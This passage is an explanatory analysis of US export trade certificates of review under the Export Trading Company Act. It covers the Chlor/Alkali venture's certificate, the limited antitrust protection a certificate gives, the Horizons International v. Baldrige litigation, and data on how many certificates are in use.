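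It is less reassuring if the worry is coordination across the whole industry. Four members who had already agreed on a price would have fewer others to persuade, and the industry had a history of price-fixing cases. The alkali producers who lost their case in New York in 1949 belonged to it, and more price-fixing suits followed in the 1960s. Some of the cases ended in consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties agree to, and one of the companies involved was a predecessor of Occidental.

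The Guidelines include past coordination in their list of market features. According to Katz, however, staff checked whether the decrees legally barred the venture, but not whether the history behind them made collusion more likely. The Third Circuit was satisfied that Commerce had considered the history, noting that the decrees applied only within the United States and exempted activities under the Webb-Pomerene Act. Those limits bear more on whether the decrees barred the venture than on whether the history made collusion more likely.

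Commerce did the analysis. Justice concurred by default because it sent no written recommendation. Commerce issued the certificate on 25 January 1985, 85 days after the application counted as submitted.

### The conditions and their limits

The certificate allowed the members to set export prices and quantities, but it imposed virtually every type of restriction that the Guidelines mention. A lawyer had to be present whenever the members discussed prices, sales or contracts, and keep a complete and accurate record. The members could not discuss domestic prices or output. No new member could join until Commerce amended the certificate.

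The membership rule is the easiest to enforce, because the certificate names everyone it protects. The rule also keeps changes in membership from undermining the finding on which the approval rested. If the venture had admitted a producer with 20 percent of the caustic soda market, the imagined merger would have added another 2 × 14 × 20 = 560 points to the index.

The ban on discussing domestic prices goes further than criminal law, which already prohibited agreements to fix them. Prosecutors have to prove an agreement, and competitors can talk about prices without clearly making one. Under the certificate, the conversation itself breaks the rules. The lawyer's presence makes it harder for a meeting about Australian prices to drift towards American ones, and investigators can read the record afterwards.

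These conditions do not prevent two sales managers from colluding by telephone with no lawyer present. Members could have done that before they had a certificate, but the venture gives them more reasons to be in touch. The conditions work best on firms that intend to obey the law but might otherwise break it by mistake.

The conditions also cannot stop members from drawing inferences from what they are allowed to discuss. To run the venture, members had to know how much caustic soda each was dedicating to export. A member that also knew roughly how much a rival's plants produced could estimate how much the rival had left to sell at home, and could hold back its own output accordingly without communicating with the rival. Having an independent accountant collect the figures would reduce this risk, but members who jointly decide on quantities need some of the detail.

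In this case, Commerce relied mainly on the venture's small market share, with the conditions as a second protection. Staff concluded that the venture would lack the power to set US prices even if its members ignored the limits on domestic coordination. If the applicants had been the leading firms in their market, Commerce would have had to rely mainly on the conditions.

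## What a certificate protects and what it leaves open

Under section 306 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 4016), a certificate removes nearly all of the government's power to bring antitrust cases over the conduct it describes. Private parties harmed by that conduct can still sue, but only through a special claim that pays less than an ordinary antitrust suit and costs the plaintiff more if it fails.

### The bar on ordinary antitrust suits

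Under section 306(a), "no criminal or civil action may be brought under the antitrust laws" over conduct that is specified in a certificate, complies with its terms, and occurs while the certificate is in effect.

For this purpose, the U.S. Congress defined "antitrust laws" to include the main federal statutes, the ban on unfair methods of competition that the FTC enforces, and every state's antitrust and unfair competition laws. A state attorney general therefore cannot get around the certificate by suing under state law. The bar on antitrust actions also removes the threat of prison for executives.

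The definition does not include the FTC's separate power over unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC can still bring a case against exporters who mislead their customers, even if the certificate covers their agreement on prices.

The bar protects "a person to whom a certificate of review is issued", which could mean only the holder, but the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act Title III Regulations* extend the protection to the members named in the certificate. A distributor or a fifth producer who helps carry out the plan but isn't named has no protection. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the holder and members have "virtual immunity" from government suits. The immunity is not complete because the Attorney General keeps one narrow power to sue.

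### The private claim

Private plaintiffs also lose their ordinary antitrust claim. Section 306(b) instead lets anyone injured by certified conduct sue if that conduct fails the section 303(a) standards. According to the Third Circuit, those four standards completely replace the usual antitrust rules in such a suit.

A certificate can change what a plaintiff has to prove. Under the per se rule, proving a price-fixing agreement is nearly enough to win. A certificate holder's agreement is already public, and the plaintiff has to show instead that it fails one of the Act's four standards.

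The certificate adds to the holder's risk in one respect. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition, but the third standard in section 303(a) uses the same words, and private parties can enforce it. Garvey thought this might be a serious problem, because the ban is vague and reaches conduct that merely tends towards an antitrust violation. Commerce tried to reduce this risk in its 1983 Guidelines, which gave court decisions on the FTC's ban "only limited precedential significance", but a judge in a private suit does not have to follow them.

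Lawyers also disagreed about how judges should read the other standards. Fugate (1982), in *The Export Trade Exception to the Antitrust Laws*, expected the Webb-Pomerene cases to remain important because the two laws were worded so similarly. Garvey thought relying on them would bring back the uncertainty the new law was supposed to remove.

The definition of "person" that decides who may apply for a certificate also appears to decide who may bring the new claim. A state can sue if it buys the goods itself and pays too much, although it cannot bring an enforcement case. Read literally, the definition excludes foreign companies, so a Chilean customer of a certified venture would have no claim. The definition also does not mention the federal government, so if a certified venture overcharged the government for food aid, the government apparently could not recover its loss under the antitrust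 laws. This makes the Guidelines' special rule on joint bids for government-financed sales more important.

A plaintiff who wins gets single damages, which cover only the proven loss, plus interest on that loss. On a loss of $10 million suffered five years before judgment, simple interest at 5 percent would add $2.5 million, a small part of the $20 million that treble damages would add. The court can also issue an injunction ordering the venture to stop, as it can in an ordinary antitrust case.

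The plaintiff has less time to sue. An ordinary antitrust plaintiff has four years from when the claim arises. Section 306 keeps that limit but also requires the plaintiff to sue within two years of having notice that the conduct fails the standards. If a rival's claim arises in January 2027 and it has notice in March 2027, it must sue by March 2029. If it has notice only in January 2030, the deadline is January 2031. The *Federal Register* publishes the members' plans, but Congress did not specify whether reading a plan counts as notice that it fails the standards.

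The court must also presume that certified conduct meets the section 303(a) standards unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. It owes the departments' decision no other deference, according to the Third Circuit, and it decides the case on the evidence the two sides present in court. A plaintiff can demand documents and testimony from the members and use facts that neither department saw.

Congress did not specify how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption. Plaintiffs in ordinary antitrust suits already have to prove their case, so the presumption adds little if it only restates that burden, but it would add more if judges treated the departments' approval as evidence.

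The last change is to fee-shifting, the rule that makes the losing side pay the winner's legal costs. In an ordinary antitrust suit, only a winning plaintiff can recover these costs. A certificate also entitles a winning defendant to recover its costs from the plaintiff, including a reasonable lawyer's fee, if the court finds that the conduct met the standards. A defendant who wins on some other ground, such as a missed deadline, does not clearly qualify.

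### A plaintiff's decision

A hypothetical example shows how these rules combine. A rival exporter believes a joint venture has cost it $10 million, and each side would spend $2 million on a lawsuit. The rival has a 30 percent chance of winning if the venture has no certificate and 15 percent if it has one, because of the different standards and the presumption. These figures are invented, and the halving in particular is a guess.

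Without a certificate, the rival spends $2 million on the suit and has a 30 percent chance of collecting $30 million and recovering its costs. Ignoring interest, the suit is worth $7.6 million on average. With a certificate, the rival has a 15 percent chance of collecting $10 million and its costs, and an 85 percent chance of paying the other side's $2 million on top of its own. It would lose $1.9 million on average, so it doesn't sue.

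The table shows what happens if each feature of the certificate applies separately.

| Rules that apply | Expected value in $ millions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.30 × 30 + 0.30 × 2 − 2 | +7.6 |
| Single damages only | 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 2 − 2 | +1.6 |
| Lower chance of winning only | 0.15 × 30 + 0.15 × 2 − 2 | +2.8 |
| Losing plaintiff pays only | 0.30 × 30 + 0.30 × 2 − 2 − 0.70 × 2 | +6.2 |
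| All three (certificate) | 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 − 2 − 0.85 × 2 | −1.9 |

Single damages reduce the value of the suit the most, by $6 million on their own, compared with $4.8 million for the lower chance of winning and $1.4 million for the risk of paying the defendant's costs. The order would be the same if Congress removed one feature at a time from a full certificate. Restoring treble damages would raise the value of the suit by $3 million, to +$1.1 million, and the rival would sue.

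But none of the three features would stop this suit by itself. The rival gives up only when single damages are combined with a lower chance of winning. If its chance stayed at 30 percent, the suit would still be worth $0.2 million, even with single damages and the risk of paying both sides' costs.

The result also does not depend entirely on the guess about the presumption. To break even on a suit, this rival would need a 6 percent chance of winning without a certificate and about 29 percent with one. Commerce says in the Guidelines that the certificate deters "lawsuits of dubious merit", and Garvey describes the presumption and the fee rule as measures against frivolous suits. In this example, though, the certificate also deters a plaintiff who has lost $10 million and has a 25 percent chance of proving it.

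The members benefit too, even if somebody does sue. Their expected cost, including their own lawyers, falls from $11.6 million to $2.1 million.

The certificate deters lawsuits less when more money is at stake. If legal costs stayed the same, a plaintiff with a 15 percent chance of winning would have reason to sue a certificate holder over any loss above about $23 million. Legal costs would probably rise in a bigger case, but not necessarily in proportion. A company that depends on a leading AI developer's models could lose far more than $23 million if several developers agreed to delay a release.

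The calculation also leaves out the value of an injunction. A rival that mainly wants to break up the venture might accept an expected loss of $1.9 million to do so, and limiting recovery to single damages does nothing to discourage that rival.

### What stays exposed

Conduct outside the certificate gets no protection, so prosecutors can bring charges over it and private plaintiffs can claim treble damages. Some conduct cannot be certified because Title III covers only export trade. Under the Guidelines, a warehouse abroad for storing exports would ordinarily qualify, and so might minor changes to a product or its packaging for a foreign market. Making the goods in the United States ordinarily would not qualify, even if the members exported all of them. If the four Chlor/Alkali members had run a plant together in Louisiana, ordinary antitrust law would have applied to it.

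Members can also lose protection by breaking a condition. If the Chlor/Alkali members had agreed on an Australian price without the lawyer their certificate required, the certificate would not have covered that agreement. The agreement would not automatically have been illegal, because a plaintiff would still have had to prove an ordinary antitrust violation, including the effect on American commerce that the FTAIA requires.

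Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to argue that the members exceeded their certificate. In the hypothetical example, a rival who could prove this would have a suit worth $7.6 million instead of −$1.9 million, assuming its chance of winning also went back to 30 percent. If the certificate requires a lawyer to keep notes, those notes could become the most important evidence for either side.

A certificate obtained by fraud, such as by hiding a plan to raise domestic prices, is void from the start, so treble damages can apply to years of past sales.

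The Attorney General can also sue under section 306(b)(5) to stop conduct "threatening clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". The Third Circuit thought this apparently included conduct that fully complied with a certificate, since ordinary antitrust law already applies to everything else. If so, the Attorney General could concur in a certificate and later ask a court to block the conduct it allows. The suit can lead only to an injunction, so the members do not risk damages or criminal penalties for what they have already done.

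Congress did not define "the national interest", and the Third Circuit could not tell whether a court would judge it by the section 303(a) standards or by something broader. Under a broader standard, the Attorney General might be able to stop a venture for reasons unrelated to competition. The words "clear and irreparable" suggest that Congress meant this power for emergencies, when it would be useful because revoking a certificate takes weeks or months.

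Finally, a certificate has no effect on foreign competition law. A joint export price that raises prices in Brazil may violate Brazilian competition law. This gap has grown since 1982. The Commerce Department's general counsel testified that more than 100 countries had antitrust laws, up from 25 fifteen years earlier (Sullivan, 2005, *Testimony of John J. Sullivan*). Commerce advises applicants to hire foreign counsel.

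Sullivan cited a survey of 55 countries in which all but four exempted their own exporters' activities from their antitrust laws, explicitly or implicitly. The American policy is therefore normal, but those countries can still use their antitrust laws to protect their own buyers from American exporters. Sullivan knew of no successful foreign challenge to certified conduct. Still, foreign authorities can read about an exporter's plan in the *Federal Register* notices, and Sullivan noted that foreign governments do comment on applications.

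### Why Congress stopped short of immunity

The limits came partly from a compromise between the House and Senate. *Antitrust Panacea, Placebo, or Pitfall?* (Ryan, 1983) compares their bills. The House bill opened certification to anyone, used the existing antitrust laws as the standard and let private parties sue for single damages. The Senate bill limited certification to export trading companies and associations and had its own list of standards. The final Act combined the Senate's approach to standards with the House's wider eligibility and single-damages suits.

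The compromise is also practical, because the departments have to predict how a venture will affect a market, and sometimes they will be wrong or the market will change. Full immunity would leave a firm harmed by the venture with no way to recover its loss. Single damages let that firm recover its loss, but without the trebling that makes antitrust suits attractive and frightens exporters. Congress later gave similar protection to research and production ventures in laws of 1984 and 1993.

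The Commerce Department has argued that the certificate is not an exemption of any kind. Sullivan made this case to the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which was reviewing the antitrust laws for Congress. Sullivan said the two departments certify only conduct they have found lawful, so a certificate confirms that a plan complies with antitrust law. Sullivan added that American antitrust law addresses harm to the home market, while certified activities relate only to exports and are "by definition beyond the purview" of that law.

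The label mattered because the Commission had asked Commerce about a proposed framework for antitrust exemptions that would make them expire unless Congress renewed them. Sullivan replied that the framework did not fit Title III, because certified conduct could not hurt American consumers, so there was no harm to weigh against the benefits. An expiry date would also undermine the certainty that exporters need for long-term contracts.

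The first part of this argument has some support. Garvey reports that the members of Congress who wrote the final bill meant the section 303(a) standards to "encompass the full range of the antitrust laws". If the departments apply these standards correctly, they will never approve an illegal plan. Sullivan could also say that in 23 years no court had found a violation in certified conduct. But that record is weak evidence that the departments were always right, because a certificate makes suits less attractive even when they have merit.

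The argument fails when the departments mistakenly approve a venture that then raises American prices. Without a certificate, the venture's members could face prosecution and treble damages, but a certificate limits their exposure to an injunction and a claim for the actual loss. It therefore exempts them from part of the law. Exports can also affect the home market. For example, the caustic soda that the Chlor/Alkali members sent abroad was not available to American buyers.

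Other officials have used the word "immunity" less carefully. Commerce's own Guidelines use "virtual immunity", the Third Circuit calls it "limited antitrust immunity", and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual* lists export trade among the statutory immunities, next to agriculture and insurance. The Third Circuit's "limited" is important because the certificate gives near-immunity from the government but only reduces liability on private claims.

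### Business review letters and Webb-Pomerene registration

Exporters have other ways to reduce their antitrust risk. A firm can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. An export association can also register under the Webb-Pomerene Act.

| | Business review letter | Webb-Pomerene registration | Certificate of review |
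|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Any proposed business conduct | Exports of goods by an association formed only to export | Exports of goods or services |
| Advance ruling | Justice's present intention | None | Finding by Commerce, with Justice's concurrence |
| Federal suits | Justice can change its mind | Possible if the conduct falls outside the exemption | Barred, except for the national-interest injunction |
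| State suits | Still possible | Still possible | Barred |
| Private damages | Treble | Treble if the conduct falls outside the exemption | Single |

Sullivan argued that a business review letter cannot match the assurance of a certificate. The difference is clearest in private suits. A favourable letter does not bind rivals or customers. They can still sue for treble damages, and they do not have to pay the defendant's costs if they lose. In the hypothetical example, the rival's suit would still be worth $7.6 million unless the letter affected its chance of winning. Firms that worry only about the Justice Department may find a letter good enough.

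Webb-Pomerene registration gives an exporter even less to rely on, because it comes with no ruling. Members who wrongly believe they are exempt can owe treble damages, and the FTC can still act against unfair methods of competition that an association uses against rival exporters. As the Third Circuit noted, the exemption does have the extra benefit of covering a member's purchase of stock in the association, which might otherwise raise a problem under the merger rules.

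Rival AI developers could already ask for a business review letter about a safety agreement, because these letters are not limited to exports. But the letter would leave them exposed to suits by state attorneys general and to private claims for treble damages. A certificate under Title III would limit both, but it covers only export trade. Most of what the developers would want to agree on, such as testing a model before its release in the United States, falls outside that category.

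## The court challenge: Horizons International v. Baldrige

Someone who objects to a certificate can sue the firms that hold it or sue the government to have it set aside. Section 305 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives "any person aggrieved" thirty days to ask a federal district court to overturn a decision as "erroneous". Courts can review Commerce's decision to grant, deny, revoke or modify a certificate, but no other agency action under Title III. A rival who asks the departments to revoke a certificate and gets no response therefore seems unable to sue them over it.

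Horizons International and Kenchem were the first to challenge the grant of a certificate. They sued on 22 February 1985, 28 days after Commerce certified Chlor/Alkali Producers International, the export venture of Goodrich, Kaiser, Occidental and Vulcan.

### What the traders alleged

Horizons, a California company, bought caustic soda and chlorine and resold them at home and abroad. Kenchem, in Pennsylvania, advised traders, including Horizons. Both were far smaller than the companies they were complaining about. Horizons had never sold more than $20 million in a year, while Goodrich alone sold about $3.2 billion in 1983.

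Traders can undercut a cartel by reselling below the producers' price. According to the two firms, the industry had responded by agreeing not to supply traders, and some producers had filed lawsuits to drain the plaintiffs' money. The firms alleged that the members of Chlor/Alkali belonged to a continuing conspiracy to fix American prices, divide up customers and limit output. They also feared that the venture would be strong enough to push them out of exporting.

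The certificate did not permit any of this domestic conduct. If the producers were fixing prices at home, the traders could already sue them for treble damages. The traders argued that the certificate would help the producers hide price fixing. Repeated meetings between sales managers from rival companies normally look suspicious, but members of a certified venture have a lawful reason to meet.

The traders had raised none of this with Commerce, which took comments from 15 November to 3 December 1984 and received none. In court they complained that the notice had appeared four days late and allowed only eighteen days for comment instead of twenty. Both courts excused the department because it had delivered the notice on time and could not control when the *Federal Register* printed it. The courts also agreed that someone who had not commented could still sue.

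### Katz vacates the certificate

The government wanted Judge Katz to rule using only the file officials had when they issued the certificate. Katz gave the traders sixty days in the spring of 1985 to take sworn testimony and collect documents. He relied on the report of the conference committee that wrote the final Act, which stated that the agency's record would "normally" be adequate without more evidence. "Normally" implied exceptions, and Katz wanted to see the evidence before deciding whether this case was one. He conceded that this might be "wasted motion".

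The table lists the witness accounts that he later described.

| Witness | Account | Members of the venture involved |
|---|---|---|
| Former marketing manager, Stauffer Chemical | Competitors held conversations that may have fixed prices, and tended not to sell to price-cutting brokers | None named as taking part; regular contact with Goodrich and Occidental |
| President of a California trading company | Discussed prices with Kaiser's marketing manager to arrange bids to Procter & Gamble | Kaiser, whose manager denied it |
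| General manager of a Chicago trader | Stauffer employees advised raising prices to keep doing business with them | None |
| Marketing executive, Olin | Had extensive talks with competitors, but not about prices; the traders said the witness had testified otherwise in 1981 | None |
| President of Kenchem, formerly at ICI Americas | Goodrich sold ICI caustic soda for export to Australia, which the traders said fixed prices and divided markets; three other producers agreed on a price increase | Goodrich |

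This evidence suggested bad habits in the industry more clearly than it showed a conspiracy among these four companies, and nothing in Katz's account of the testimony implicated Vulcan. The traders added records from an FTC case over Goodrich's purchase of plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC, both chlorine derivatives. They also had an economist, who thought the departments had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own concentration figures. The economist pointed to barriers to entry, similar production costs, demand that responded little to price and the ease of punishing a price-cutter, and argued that in such a market, a certificate that let competitors exchange information was likely to lead to collusion.

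On 3 January 1986 Katz vacated the certificate and sent the application back to the departments. He did not find that the members were conspiring, or that the venture failed the section 303(a) standards. He found that the departments had not considered important parts of the problem, which made their decision "arbitrary, capricious, and an abuse of discretion", the usual ground on which American courts overturn an agency's decision. He told them to answer five questions:

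1. Were the old conspiracies still going on, did the members belong to them, and would they probably use the certificate as a cover?
2. Did the existing consent decrees forbid the certified conduct?
3. If not, did the industry's history suggest a high risk that the venture would be used to fix domestic prices?
4. Were vinyl chloride and PVC part of the chlorine market, so that the FTC's case against Goodrich mattered?
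5. Did the members export so little chlorine that including it was a sham?

The last question arose from the agency's own file, which showed that Chlor/Alkali had told officials it did not expect to export chlorine. It wanted chlorine in the certificate mainly because demand for chlorine drives the output of both chemicals, and the members could not sensibly discuss exports of one without the other. That reason is plausible, but including chlorine gave four domestic competitors permission to coordinate on a product they hardly sold abroad.

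Katz did reject one of the traders' arguments, that Congress had meant certificates for small and medium-sized firms. Members of Congress had talked a lot about such firms, but they opened the programme to "any applicant" that met the standards.

### The Third Circuit reverses

A three-judge panel of the Third Circuit reversed Katz in January 1987. The traders had argued that the appeal came too early because the application was going back to the departments. The panel disagreed, because Katz had taken away a legal right that the members already held and the government might never get another chance to contest his view of the record. On this reasoning, a holder whose certificate a court has vacated can appeal without waiting for the departments to finish a second review.

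The court then considered what evidence a judge may use. The traders wanted something close to a new trial on whether the venture met the standards, and the Third Circuit refused, as Katz had. It noted that section 305 covers refusals as well as grants. If judges decided these cases afresh, it would be up to them to grant antitrust protection when a refused applicant sued, and the Constitution may not allow courts to do a licensing agency's work.

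The Third Circuit held that Katz also could not adopt his compromise, which was to gather new evidence and make the departments consider it. A court reviews an agency's decision on the material the agency had. If that material does not support the decision, the court can send the case back for more investigation or a better explanation. If the agency's reasons are not in the file, the court can have the officials testify about them. Here the Commerce staff's memoranda set out the economic reasoning clearly, so the court saw no need for testimony.

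The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the ninety-day deadline. Katz thought it understandable that the departments had missed the traders' evidence in so short a time, but that they had to consider it now. The Third Circuit reasoned that Congress had told officials to collect the data and given them a short time to do it, so a judge could not set that limit "to naught" by demanding a different record afterwards.

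This did not settle the case, because Katz had also ruled that the departments' explanation was inadequate even on their own file. The Third Circuit called the explanation "carefully reasoned", and again took into account how little time Congress had allowed. It noted that Occidental was already exporting chlorine and that Vulcan hoped to start. Although the court had just confined the traders to the agency's record, it also supported the agency with evidence from outside that record, citing Commerce's 1986 *U.S. Industrial Outlook* for a rise in chlorine exports during 1985. The officials who issued the certificate in January 1985 cannot have seen that figure.

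The courts also differed over what the departments had done about the consent decrees. According to the Third Circuit, staff had concluded that the decrees did not prohibit the venture, and that a decree would prevail if it conflicted with the certificate. Katz wrote in one passage that the departments had looked at whether the decrees barred certification, and in another that the government's lawyer had conceded they never determined whether the certified conduct violated the decrees. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the Third Circuit did not mention the concession.

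### The Attorney General's part in the case

Katz had refused to drop the Attorney General from the suit. A certificate needs the agreement of both the Commerce and Justice Departments, so Katz thought it illogical to review only Commerce's part of the decision.

The Third Circuit ordered the Attorney General's dismissal from the case because the objector gets everything it asked for if a court sets aside the Secretary of Commerce's decision. The judges also considered the Attorney General's power to sue later to protect the national interest. If the Attorney General had been a party to an earlier suit over the certificate, a court would have to decide how far that judgment limited the later suit. The Third Circuit left open what happens when a refused applicant sues, but suggested that an Attorney General who had withheld concurrence might well be a necessary party in that case.

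The Third Circuit's ruling that an objector cannot bring the Justice Department into court is procedurally sensible, but it may leave a judge with only the Commerce Department's analysis. In this case Justice had agreed by not replying, so the file contained none of its reasoning.

### Security for the holder, or a better-tested decision

Katz's approach would have made certificates much less useful. The departments approved Chlor/Alkali in 85 days, but the litigation then took nearly two years, and the members had no certificate for about one of them. They had wanted to bid for multi-year contracts in Australia, which are difficult to commit to when the legal protection for a joint price may disappear halfway through.

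His approach would also have rewarded opponents for keeping quiet. Staff could answer comments before issuing the certificate, but opponents who waited and sued could question managers across the industry under oath and use the results to reopen the decision. His first question would have been nearly impossible to answer in time, because finding out whether an industry is secretly fixing prices can take prosecutors years, and Congress gave the departments three months for the whole application.

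Still, the traders could not have produced all of their evidence in eighteen days. A short letter could have cited the court decisions and the FTC's complaint against Goodrich, which were already public, and described Horizons' own trouble in getting supplies. But a trader cannot compel a competitor's marketing manager to testify during a comment period, and the economist could not have criticised the staff's calculations before seeing them.

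The Third Circuit's rule gives the holder a dependable certificate but allows a less thorough investigation. Much of the file came from the applicant. Commerce also interviewed other companies in the industry, but members of a cartel were unlikely to report it. Customers and traders were the ones with a reason to object, and if they miss the notice, the file will probably lack their account. The ruling therefore makes the few weeks allowed for comment very important, because an objector who did not comment can still sue but cannot add the missing evidence.

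If the aim is to make an advance approval worth having, I think the Third Circuit was right to keep out the traders' new evidence. Its view of the departments' explanation is harder to defend. On Katz's reading of the file, staff never asked whether the industry's history made collusion more likely, although the Guidelines call for that question. The court could have excluded the new evidence and still required the departments to address it. They could have done so in a few pages of analysis, without investigating the whole industry.

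### The suit against the holder

The Third Circuit did not treat the certificate as final. It pointed out that injured parties can still sue the holder under section 306, on a fresh record and with no deference to the departments beyond the presumption of lawfulness. A trial can therefore reveal errors that the departments missed in their ninety-day review.

This is a reasonable division of labour, though it helps some objectors more than others. A suit to set aside a certificate can stop a harmful plan before it starts. Section 306 covers a person who "has been injured", even when the plaintiff wants only an injunction. Read literally, it makes a trader who expects to lose its suppliers wait until it has lost them before suing. The trader then sues for single damages and risks paying the other side's legal fees. A firm the size of Horizons could have to pay those of four large chemical companies.

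The route also does little about the danger that worried Katz most, a secret agreement on domestic prices. Victims could bring an ordinary antitrust suit, but they would have to discover the agreement first.

A small AI developer that objected to a certified safety agreement among its larger rivals would be in much the same position under these rules. It would have about three weeks to submit its evidence to the government. After that, its best remedy would be an expensive lawsuit for harm it had already suffered.

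### Litigation since 1987

Sullivan, testifying for Commerce in 2005, described *Horizons* as the only reported appellate decision on the programme. It still appears to be the only one, although a suit that settled early would leave no published opinion. Sullivan also credited the two departments' careful running of the programme for the absence of any successful challenge to certified conduct.

The absence of rulings against certificate holders would be impressive if firms injured by certified conduct usually sued, but if few sue, even a careless programme is likely to have a clean record. Suppose Commerce had issued 100 certificates and one in ten was a mistake that injured a firm. If one in ten of the injured firms sued and half of those won, each certificate would have a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent chance of leading to a ruling against its holder. The chance of no such ruling across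 all 100 certificates would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If only one certificate in a hundred was a mistake, that chance would be 95 percent.

If every injured firm sued, however, the careless programme would have a 0.6 percent chance of a clean record and the careful one a 61 percent chance, so a clean record would be strong evidence of care. The numbers are invented, but they show that the value of Sullivan's evidence depends mostly on how often victims sue, and the rules on damages and legal costs discourage them from suing.

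In the early years there was also little certified trade to sue over. Mendelowitz (1986), in *Implementation of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982*, presented GAO's findings to a Senate subcommittee five months after Katz's ruling. Of 40 certificate holders that had filed annual reports, 16 had closed or were still getting organised, and the other 24 reported a total of about $60 million in exports. Low trade cannot explain the lack of later lawsuits, because certified exports had exceeded $10 billion a year since 2001, according to Sullivan. Perhaps the departments did choose well which certificates to grant, but the buyers most likely to pay a cartel's prices were abroad, and the Act apparently gives foreign companies no right to sue.

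Joint exporters without a certificate do get sued. In *International Raw Materials v. Stauffer Chemical* (E.D. Pa. 1989), a company that ran a terminal in Washington State for loading soda ash onto ships brought antitrust claims against a registered Webb-Pomerene association and all its members. The defendants had to argue in court that the 1918 exemption covered them. Certificate holders have had so few disputes of this kind that some basic questions remain unanswered, including how much evidence a plaintiff needs to overcome the presumption of lawfulness. *Horizons* did not test this because it was a suit against the government.

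## How many certificates there are and who uses them

The International Trade Administration's 2024 *Supporting Statement* reports that 69 organisations held certificates of review that year, less than half the number in force in 2003. Most of the known holders are small trading firms or associations of producers, and a few share out a foreign import quota among American exporters.

### Certificates in force

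Commerce issued the first certificates on 25 October 1983, a year after Congress passed the Act. GAO's *Export Promotion* (1986) counted 57 holders on 1 October 1985, of which 28 sold export services and 29 produced at least some of their exports. Some digitised copies of the report print the total as 67, but the two groups add up to 57, which is also the figure in GAO's summary. Commerce had not denied any application by then, though applicants had withdrawn many and Commerce had returned others as incomplete.

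Mendelowitz, testifying for GAO, put the number of certificates at 61 in March 1986 and 62 in June. *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions* (Levenstein and Suslow 2005) has the best series for later years. It counts the certificates announced in the *Federal Register* and subtracts the 37 that Commerce had revoked. The total grew by about 15 a year until 1990 and levelled off near 150 in the mid-1990s.

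| Date | Certificates or holders | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | 57 | About 230, besides the holders |
| June 1986 | 62 | About 263, besides the holders |
| 1990 | 119 | Not reported |
| 1996 | 148 | Not reported |
| 2002 | 150 | Not reported |
| 2003 | 153 or 162 | Not reported |
| 2005 | Not reported | About 5,000 |
| 2018 | 76 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 69 | Not reported |

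Levenstein and Suslow give two figures for the number of certificates in 2003, 153 in their text and 162 in their table, and do not explain the difference. The lower figure fits the trend better, because 162 would mean a net gain of 12 in one year, the largest since 1989.

Both figures may be too high. Waller, a law professor whom Levenstein and Suslow cite, found that Commerce had issued 182 certificates by the end of June 2001, and that holders had since given up some of them. Levenstein and Suslow count 149 in existence that year, 33 fewer. Revocations could account for nearly all of that gap, so Levenstein and Suslow may have subtracted few of the certificates that holders gave up voluntarily. Someone counting *Federal Register* notices could easily miss those.

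The International Trade Administration's *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2018), an earlier version of the 2024 paperwork estimate, counted 76 holders. Part of the drop from about 150 may come from a change in method, since the agency was counting the holders that owed it an annual report. But one or two defunct certificates in each year's notices would not explain a fall by half. Commerce had issued at least 190 certificates by 2003, so the 69 holders in 2024 represent at most about 36 percent of all certificates issued.

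The certificate did better than the older Webb-Pomerene exemption, at least for a time. Levenstein and Suslow count 36 Webb-Pomerene associations in 1980 and 12 in 2003, and a footnote gives the latest number as six. By October 1985, four of the associations, which exported cherries, wood chips, soda ash and textile machinery, were also members of certified ventures or held certificates themselves.

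### Applications and amendments

In both 2018 and 2024, the International Trade Administration expected about nine applications a year. Most of these are probably applications to amend existing certificates. The number of holders fell from 76 to 69 between the two estimates. If all nine applications a year had been for new certificates and Commerce had approved them, it would have issued 54 in those six years, and 61 holders would have had to leave to produce that drop.

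Northwest Fruit Exporters has held its certificate since 11 June 1984 and had amended it fifteen times by December 2005. The application number for the fifteenth amendment contained a 16, apparently because the original application counted as the first. The number for its July 2025 application contains a 36, according to PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales*, a summary of the official notice. If the numbering method hasn't changed, the group has applied for about one amendment a year for two decades. The almond and rice associations' 2025 applications were also for amendments.

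Counting *Federal Register* notices can mislead in another way, because each successful application produces two. The International Trade Administration's *Federal Register Notices 2008* (2008) lists twelve notices from January to April of that year but only eleven organisations, because Artalex Global appears on both 23 January and 16 April. The 84-day gap suggests that the first notice was for its application and the second for its certificate.

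### Companies covered

In the mid-1980s each certificate covered about four companies besides the holder. Sullivan told the Antitrust Modernization Commission in December 2005 that certificates protected about 5,000 companies. With roughly 155 certificates in force, that would be an average of 32 companies each.

An average of 32 seems high compared with the examples Commerce published. The International Trade Administration's *Sample Certificates* include a farm group with seven members, a trade association's certificate with eight, a shippers' association with thirteen, and a manufacturer with none. A few very large groups could have raised the average, but Sullivan did not explain how Commerce arrived at 5,000.

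The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company*, an undated web page that invites firms to apply, gives a lower number: more than 2,000 companies have received certificates "to date." This may be the number of companies protected now, which would be about 29 for each of the 69 holders, close to the 2005 average. It cannot be the total ever protected if 5,000 companies had protection in 2005, and it cannot be the number of holders to date, which would be in the hundreds. If it is the current number, coverage has shrunk by more than half since 2005 because the number of certificates has.

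### What the companies export

The Antitrust Modernization Commission asked Commerce how much trade resulted from the certificates. Commerce replied with *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates*, which gives these figures in billions of dollars. The percentages in the third row are calculated from the first two rows.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
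| Exports by companies with certificates | 12.7 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 10.4 (incomplete) |
| Exports by all small and medium-sized firms | 182.0 | 158.5 | 171.5 | Not yet available |
| First row as a percentage of the second | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.6 | |
| All US exports | 731.0 | 693.3 | 723.7 | 817.9 |

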